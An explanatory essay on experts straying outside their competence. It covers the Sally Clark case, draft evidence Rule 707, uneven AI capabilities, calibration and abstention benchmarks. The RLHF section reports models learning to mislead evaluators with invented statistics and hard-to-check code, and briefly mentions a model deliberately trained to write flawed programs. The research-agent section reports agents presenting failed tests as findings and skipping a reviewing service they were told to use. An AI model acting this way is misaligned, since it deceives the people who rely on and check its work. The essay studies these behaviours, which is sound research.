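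Even if correct, 1 in 73 million would have been the chance that a family would suffer two sudden infant deaths, calculated before either baby had died. Mistaking that for the probability that Clark was innocent is an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The jury already knew that both babies were dead and had to decide why. Double murder is also extremely rare, so the useful comparison is between the two explanations. Suppose that 1 in 365 million such families suffers a double murder (another invented number), and that there are no other possible causes. Two sudden infant deaths would then be five times as likely as two murders, and the probability that Clark was innocent would be 5/6, or about 83%, before the jury considered the medical evidence.

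Meadow took the calculation from the study, which multiplied the two figures but included a caution that the result left out other factors that might run in families. He could therefore say, much as Atlas could, that he was only relying on other researchers, but the Court of Appeal later noted that he had mentioned none of the study's qualifications to the jury. Anyone who offers such a number as evidence in a murder trial has to understand what it can prove, and that takes statistical skill. Whether two deaths in one family were natural is a hybridized question, and Meadow was an expert on only part of it.

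The trial judge warned the jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics, but let them hear the figure. They convicted Clark by ten votes to two. Her first appeal failed in 2000, when the judges accepted that the statistics were flawed but thought they had made little difference. The following year the Royal Statistical Society said publicly that the figure had no statistical basis. It then asked the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, to ensure that only qualified statisticians presented statistical evidence.

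The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, after Clark had spent more than three years in prison. It did so because Alan Williams, the pathologist who had examined both babies, had failed to disclose laboratory results showing the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in samples from the second, including his spinal fluid. A jury that knew about the results might have concluded that he had died of an infection. The judges did not hear full argument on Meadow's statistical figure and did not base their decision on it, but they suspected that it had greatly influenced the jury. They said that the appeal would probably have succeeded on that ground alone.

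In 2005 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off its register. Its panel told him he should not have strayed outside his expertise. A High Court judge reversed this decision in February 2006, accepting that Meadow had made an honest mistake. That October the Court of Appeal ruled that expert witnesses are not immune from professional discipline, but it agreed by two votes to one that he was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. Regulators can therefore punish a doctor for testifying outside his expertise, but an honest failure to recognize its limits may not be enough to justify punishment.

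### Approving a witness and approving an answer

The courts in both cases already had some rules about expertise. Texas judges had to decide whether experts were qualified; *Daubert* came later and would not have bound them anyway. The current English criminal rules also came after Clark's trial, but *The Ikarian Reefer* had set out the expert's duty six years before it. The judge in Weeks's case did not apply the qualification test, which Cameron and Day would plainly have failed. Clark's judge could have applied the same test correctly and still let Meadow testify, because a paediatrician is qualified to discuss infant deaths.

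Judges usually decide whether a witness is qualified before the testimony begins, but an expert can trespass in a single answer. If a field is a set of questions, as Ballantyne proposes, a witness may be qualified to answer most of the questions in a trial but not all of them. Someone has to notice when a question falls outside the witness's field, but the lawyers and the judge are novices too. For example, a paediatrician who multiplies two risks of infant death is answering a statistical question but still seems to be talking about paediatrics.

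Satta suggests that jurors can also treat the choice of a trespasser as a clue. Lawyers prefer to call real experts, so they may have called a trespasser because no real expert would say what they needed. This fits Weeks's trial fairly well, since Cameron and Day claimed more than the prosecution's own specialist was willing to. It doesn't fit Clark's, where the prosecutors may not have realised that they needed a statistician. A party may also call a less suitable witness because it can't afford a better one, and Satta warns that if judges make the standard for experts too strict, some people will be unable to get expert help at all.

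Judges reject some expert witnesses for lack of qualification. Carol Krafka and colleagues surveyed American federal judges in 1998 about their most recent civil trial with expert evidence. Of those who had excluded or limited an expert's testimony, about two in five gave the witness's lack of qualification as a reason. The survey relied on judges' memories and can't show how many experts they unknowingly allowed to testify outside their field. A better measure would have specialists check experts' answers in a sample of trials against each expert's training.

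The Royal Statistical Society's proposal would have helped Clark more than a stricter check on Meadow's credentials. Neither side called a statistician at her trial. Before a trial, judges could ask each expert which figures they will use and who calculated them, then require a suitable expert to explain any that matter. That would take time and money, but it would test the specific claim the jury will hear.

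### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

American judges now also face evidence produced by machines. If an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the expert's testimony. But Furman notes that the rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the system's output alone, or through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. His committee drafted a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion.

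The original draft, which covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness, drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, objected that the draft could make it harder to use evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Others feared that poorer parties couldn't afford the technical experts they would need. The American Civil Liberties Union, however, wanted a rule soon because it believed that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

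The committee then rewrote the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence". A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests of its accuracy. The party would also have to notify its opponent.

An AI system has no degree or medical licence for a judge to examine, so the draft applies only the parts of Rule 702 that concern the testimony. The explanatory note still includes a check similar to asking whether a witness has left their field. It identifies using a system for purposes its makers didn't intend as a problem, and judges are to consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. A program that has proved accurate on one population might therefore fail this check when a party uses it on another.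 The judge would be checking a particular answer more than approving a witness in advance, but would still usually depend on a human expert to say whether the circumstances are alike.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to release the new version for public comment until it had heard from specialists in technology and law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The specialists met the committee on 15 October and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

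## Why people misjudge where an AI system is competent

Draft Rule 707 would have judges ask whether anyone has tested an AI system in circumstances like those of the case. Most users have no such test to consult. They see a system do one thing well and assume it can do another, as they would with a new colleague.

It is usually safe to assume that a person who does one task well can do a closely related one. Someone who can do calculus with several variables can almost certainly do it with one, because she had to learn that first. An AI system may not have learned in that order. It can do some tasks very well and fail others that people would expect to be no harder, which is called a jagged capability profile. A chemist's success on one chemistry problem is a fairly good guide to his work on others, though a poor guide to how well he can judge a cancer trial. An AI system's success on one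 question can be a poor guide to how it will do even on a similar question in the same subject.

### Human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, set out the reasoning that people seem to use. They treat a person's results in a subject as the product of a single underlying ability and the difficulty of each task. A right answer to a hard question is then strong evidence of high ability, and a wrong answer to an easy question is strong evidence of low ability. Designers of standardised tests make similar assumptions. The mistake, which Dreyfuss and Raux call "human projection", is to apply the human scale of difficulty to a machine. In their model:

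perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults and, in August 2023, to ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the ones people found easiest, and none of the adults showed this pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict another person's. Both groups expected more failures on the problems that people find harder. The expected decline in accuracy was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for people, but ChatGPT's actual accuracy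 did not decline. Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that people predicted one another's performance fairly accurately but overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones.

That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the predictions show how people reason when they have little other information. They seem to reason the same way about an AI system's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would decide on a user's behalf. Their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

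*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests why people's intuitions about an AI system's competence fail. People monitor their own work and correct their mistakes on many different tasks. If an AI system produces similar answers without the processes people use, it may succeed at one task and fail at another that a person who could do the first would usually manage.

### When a low score shows a gap

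To show that a system's abilities are uneven, someone has to compare tasks that people find about equally hard, or find a system failing the easier of two tasks. A system that scores 95% on school arithmetic and 40% on olympiad problems may not be uneven, because people's scores would fall too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a suitable comparison, in which a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may correctly define a concept such as metaphor and then do badly at recognising metaphors in a text. Anyone who understood the definition would find the second task easy. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) named this "potemkin understanding".

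*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed recent studies of single systems. It took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed in character. Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a long task by running code and using other tools, answer each question and write a paper. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

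The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and written up the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that trying a few signals without success doesn't show that there are none to find. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw much the same problems.

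The contrast between good engineering and rejected research is only weak evidence of a jagged profile, because most people would also find it harder to produce publishable research than to get the machines working. Many excellent engineers have never published at NeurIPS. The agents' smaller failures are stronger evidence, because a person who can repair a crashing server can usually keep a paper within a page limit. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used a paid reviewing service the researchers had told it to use. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the budget at any time and their papers still fell short of the agents' own standard.

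Specialists also underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, to predict what would happen. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Their overall forecast was also sensible, with a median estimate of a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

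The study covered only two research questions, so it can't show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They released the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

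### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people reason from one answer to the next, which they call the "human generalization function". In their survey, each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the survey gathered 18,972 examples.

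Most pairs of questions chosen at random had no effect on people's estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, is little evidence that the model can do arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and included more of those. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that people react more to mistakes.

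Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how a better model can give worse results. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A user who tries the second concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

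To see whether this happens with real models, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer, then compared those beliefs with the models' actual performance. Suppose b is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will get a question right. The score for that question is:

- b, if the model gets it right
- α × (1 − b), if the model gets it wrong

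A higher α puts more weight on spotting the model's mistakes. A user with a given α relies on the model only when her confidence, b, is at least α/(1 + α), so she needs to be 50% confident if α is 1 and 99% confident if α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.569) for users who need to be only 50% confident, but the lowest (0.379) for users who need to be 99% confident, as they might for medical advice. The far smaller Alpaca had the highest score at that level, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the larger models' successes can make people overconfident about the questions those models get wrong.

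The reversal appears in the reported figures but is very small. The eight scores differ by only 0.013 at the 99% level, compared with 0.103 at the 50% level, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of how people would react to a single answer, whereas someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen thousands. The result shows that a more capable model can mislead its users more, but not that this is usual, and all eight models are now old.

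### 758 consultants and a misleading business case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured how much such misjudgments can harm people's work. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its consulting staff. The researchers randomly gave some consultants GPT-4, gave others GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts, and left the rest without AI.

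Some of the consultants did 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4 well, all part of developing and marketing a new product. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

Other consultants had to solve a business case by combining figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. Some of the consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 would presumably have got it right without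 it.

This result is better evidence of a jagged profile than a low score on a hard test would be, because most of the consultants could solve the case unaided. But the researchers had looked for a task the model would fail, so the experiment can't show how much of a consultant's ordinary work it would also fail. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer systems may handle the case easily.

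*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds on this experiment to develop a theory of how people use uneven systems. In this theory, a system's value depends partly on whether users can find the tasks it does reliably, so a model that performs very well on average can still be hard to use well. Finding those tasks is difficult because small changes in the wording, length or format of a request can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

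### Trust that spreads between tasks

People seem to form a single opinion of an AI system and apply it to everything the system does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) calls this a "general intelligence bias".

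*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's trust in an AI carries over from one kind of task to another. In the study, 240 American adults used what appeared to be one AI assistant to check sentences for grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, with ten questions of each kind and the order of the tasks varied. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

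Participants who gave the assistant's accuracy a 10-point higher estimate at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. So someone who finished a task thinking the assistant was right 90% of the time would start the next about 12 points more confident in it than someone who finished at 50%. After the researchers accounted for these impressions, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no detectable difference. Participants with higher AI literacy scores started out more optimistic.

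Biswas and colleagues treat all of this carry-over as irrational, because an ideal user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is too strict, since users go wrong only when they carry over too much. If a system's abilities are even loosely connected, it makes sense to expect more from one that has just done well, and the participants couldn't know in advance that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately.

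The earlier formula for expected reliability shows what that can cost. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a system is right 90% of the time on tasks it does well and 55% of the time on others. A user who has seen it do one task well thinks there is an 80% chance that its competence carries over to a second, but the true figure is 40%:

what she expects: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83

what she gets: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.69

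She expects 17 mistakes in every 100 answers and gets 31. She will probably notice most of the mistakes if the second task is drafting birthday messages, but if it is checking drug interactions, she may not find out about them until someone is ill.

### Whether experience corrects expectations

Users could start with the wrong value of t and correct it with experience. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues adjusted their estimates in the right direction as they saw more answers, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. After ten questions, many of their estimates would still have been some way off.

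Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice. Their 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems came from a set that was easy for people and half from a set that was hard for them, and participants could see which set each problem came from. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard one, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems from each set.

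The AI's presentation made a considerable difference. For one group, it had a name and seemed to type out its answers, as commercial chatbots do. Only 55% of this group settled on the best policy, and 34% gave the AI every problem. For the other group, the researchers described the AI as a "black box" and removed the humanlike features, and 73% settled on the best policy while 15% gave the AI every problem. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Participants also saw only the result of the option they had picked, as users usually do, so anyone who stopped giving easy problems to people also stopped learning how well people did on them.

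Users can also give up on a good system too soon. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions, had given a useless answer. Some parents saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, while others saw stranger ones that were no less helpful. In Dreyfuss and Raux's hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where in the car to install the seat is useless but understandable, while a reply about brands of baby food is bizarre. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to Dewey over a link to some articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Such a strange reply would suggest serious confusion in a person, but Raux said on Colloquy that 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful.

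A more recent experiment found less evidence of this reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents among those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams and 25 among those who had seen it fail on complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

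Anthis and colleagues expected the mistakes on simple diagrams to put people off more. They suggest that users care about whether a tool's mistakes match their expectations and how clearly they can see where it makes them. People know when to use a calculator, even though it is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a single kind of task in order of difficulty, so the pattern of mistakes was easy to learn. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters in the morning and tax questions in the afternoon gets no such demonstration. This may explain why people adapted better to the diagram tool than to the assistant with three hidden levels of accuracy, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

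### Closing the gaps or testing for them

Newer systems may be reducing the problem. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents can now reproduce published research far better than two years ago, and that a similar agent on an earlier Claude model built and released an iPhone app by itself. Their experiments show improvement on at least one of the weaknesses they describe. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent found and used data that had changed in the real world, whereas the Claude agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. If systems keep improving on their weaknesses, the level of trust that is now too high may become about right.

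Higher scores alone wouldn't show that a system's abilities have become more even, because it can improve on every task and remain just as uneven. Researchers would need to track tasks that people find equally hard and see whether the differences in the system's performance on them shrink. Rarer gaps are also harder to discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user tries ten kinds of task at random. If the system fails one kind in five, she has about an 11% chance of seeing no failures. If it fails one kind in 50, that chance rises to about 82%. She will see fewer failures with the second system, but she is less likely to be checking its work when one occurs.

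Users can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a system on the task they have in mind. A firm that wants to sort invoices can run the system on old invoices that its staff have already sorted, but it needs a fair number of them. On 20 invoices, a system that is right 69% of the time will get at least 17 right in about 9% of tests, and the firm could mistake it for the 83% accurate system it was hoping for. On 100 invoices, the same system will get 83 or more right less than 1% of the time. The test invoices also have to resemble the ones the firm will send, since small changes in a request can change the result.

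Testing works best when somebody knows the right answers. Vafa and colleagues point out that many everyday uses, such as replying to a client's email, have no standard test, and that nobody could write one for every purpose. InnoCentive's firms could pay a crystallographer for an answer about toxicology because they could check it. To check the two agents' papers, Kirgis and colleagues needed researchers who had already spent months on the same questions, and reviewing each paper properly took so long that they could study only two.

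## Whether an AI system can signal the limits of its own competence

A firm can test an AI system on invoices its staff have already sorted, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has nothing to check the answer against. A careful lawyer asked the same question would say that medicine is outside her field. A language model could give a similar warning by stating how likely its answer is to be right, or by declining to answer.

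### Calibration and abstention, field by field

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. A model abstains when it declines to answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. Abstention depends on calibration. A user can tell a model to answer only if it is at least 90% confident, but this protects her only if answers with that confidence are right about 90% of the time.

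In an early study, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that, with suitable prompts, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of whether their own answers were correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this study as evidence that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty.

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in one field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence:

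| Field | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Drug interactions | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall and slightly underconfident about software. But someone who asks it only about drugs will expect 20 mistakes in every 100 answers and get 47. If she tells it to abstain when its confidence is below 75%, it will still answer every question.

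An AI system's calibration should be measured separately in each field, but a field can be very narrow, and each one needs enough test questions. A test with only 20 questions on drug interactions, for example, could easily miss moderate overconfidence.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

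Kalai and colleagues trace them partly to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard, in a statistical sense, as sorting valid statements from errors. Roughly:

rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting valid statements from errors

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning suggests a model will make more of these errors in fields whose facts rarely appear in its training text.

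Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is avoidable, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. The two claims are compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know".

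Developers could teach models to abstain during the training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

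They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, the penalty for a mistake is 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should abstain. Under the usual scoring, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6.

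Some evidence suggests that later training damages calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. The argument about benchmarks shows that guessing raises a model's score, but not how much guessing would stop if the scoring changed. Three of the four researchers who made the argument worked at OpenAI, and a company that builds models can choose what to reward in training, whatever the public benchmarks measure.

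### Questions that nobody could answer

If a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, a vet will ask what the dog weighs before working out the dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. It combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some left out necessary information, while others rested on a false premise, had no known answer, or concerned events after the model's training. The researchers also made standard mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the question.

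A test of 20 AI models measured how often each one declined to answer when it should have. The models nearly always declined on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. In the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) made almost no difference on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They took two models trained to work through problems in writing before answering, and compared each with the model it was built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics problems, where they often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Their written reasoning frequently contained doubts that didn't appear in the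 final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but don't abstain.

Another language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human judgments in 88% of a sample. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

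AbstentionBench also tests something slightly different from recognising the limits of a field. The vet who asks for the dog's weight isn't admitting that dogs are outside her field, since nobody could answer without knowing the weight. A trespasser's question usually has an answer that other people are better able to find. The closest match in the benchmark is its questions about events after a model's training, which a better-informed source could answer.

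### Knowledge and error by subject

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models recognise what they don't know. The researchers, who work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Only a specialist should know the answers, and the models couldn't search for them. The researchers told each model that it was better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

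One index scores AI models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

The results below for four of the models show how much this depends on abstention. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the rounded figures that Jackson and colleagues published.

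| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. Someone who would act on any answer might have been safer with Haiku, though she would have had to look elsewhere much more often.

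The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering, and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model based on its results in the relevant domain.

The index is an imperfect measure of trespassing. A model that gets 40% of health questions right and 40% wrong scores zero, and so does one that gets 10% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest, although the second is much better at signalling its limits. To find out whether a model becomes more cautious where it is less competent, researchers would have to compare how often it declines to answer in its strong and weak subjects.

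These scores come from November 2025, and developers have since released newer models. The questions also test recall of short facts, such as the name of a case, so a system might do well on them and still misjudge a clinical trial.

### Training on the approval of people who can't check

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the second model learns this preference. A model can therefore score higher by sounding sure than by admitting ignorance.

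Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with RLHF on each task. For the reading task, they used two sources of human judgments. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

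They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming, to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten.

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 or 9 percentage points for answers about passages, depending on the source of the training judgments, and by 14 points for programs. The models had barely become more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version and from 47% to 70% in the other. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

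The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, and faulty programs often passed them all.

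The evaluators in this experiment were working within their field but were short of time. A rater who doesn't know the subject faces a similar problem, and more time may not help her. Without medical training, for example, she can judge whether a medical answer is clear and sounds confident, but often can't judge whether it is right. RLHF could then make a model more persuasive in the fields where its raters were novices. Wen and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the models they used were small (about 7 billion parameters) and are now old.

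### Making mistakes cost more than silence

When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But this training needs known answers, which are easier to supply for programming exercises than for medical advice.

Rewarding correct answers can also discourage abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers and on human preferences improved abstention in most situations, though not when a question lacked necessary information. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made the models worse at abstaining. Training on correctness can therefore reduce persuasive mistakes but encourage guessing if a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't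 know". Confidence targets would fix this by penalizing mistakes more heavily, if developers used them in training as well as in tests.

An easier option is to tell a model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt doing this made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, while declining few additional questions that they should have answered. The researchers doubt that it improves the models' grasp of uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues' instructions also encouraged models to admit ignorance, but GPT-5 still answered about half of the questions incorrectly.

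Researchers have also tried to use a model's internal activity to detect misleading answers. One method almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did no better than chance on mistakes that ordinary RLHF had made more convincing. Success on deliberately planted faults is therefore a poor guide to whether a method will catch unintended ones.

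### Whether a machine can be an authority, or trespass

Strictly speaking, only an expert can trespass. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. On their view, a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Ferrario's institute, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds in *New Publication*, its announcement of the paper, that AI alone can have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

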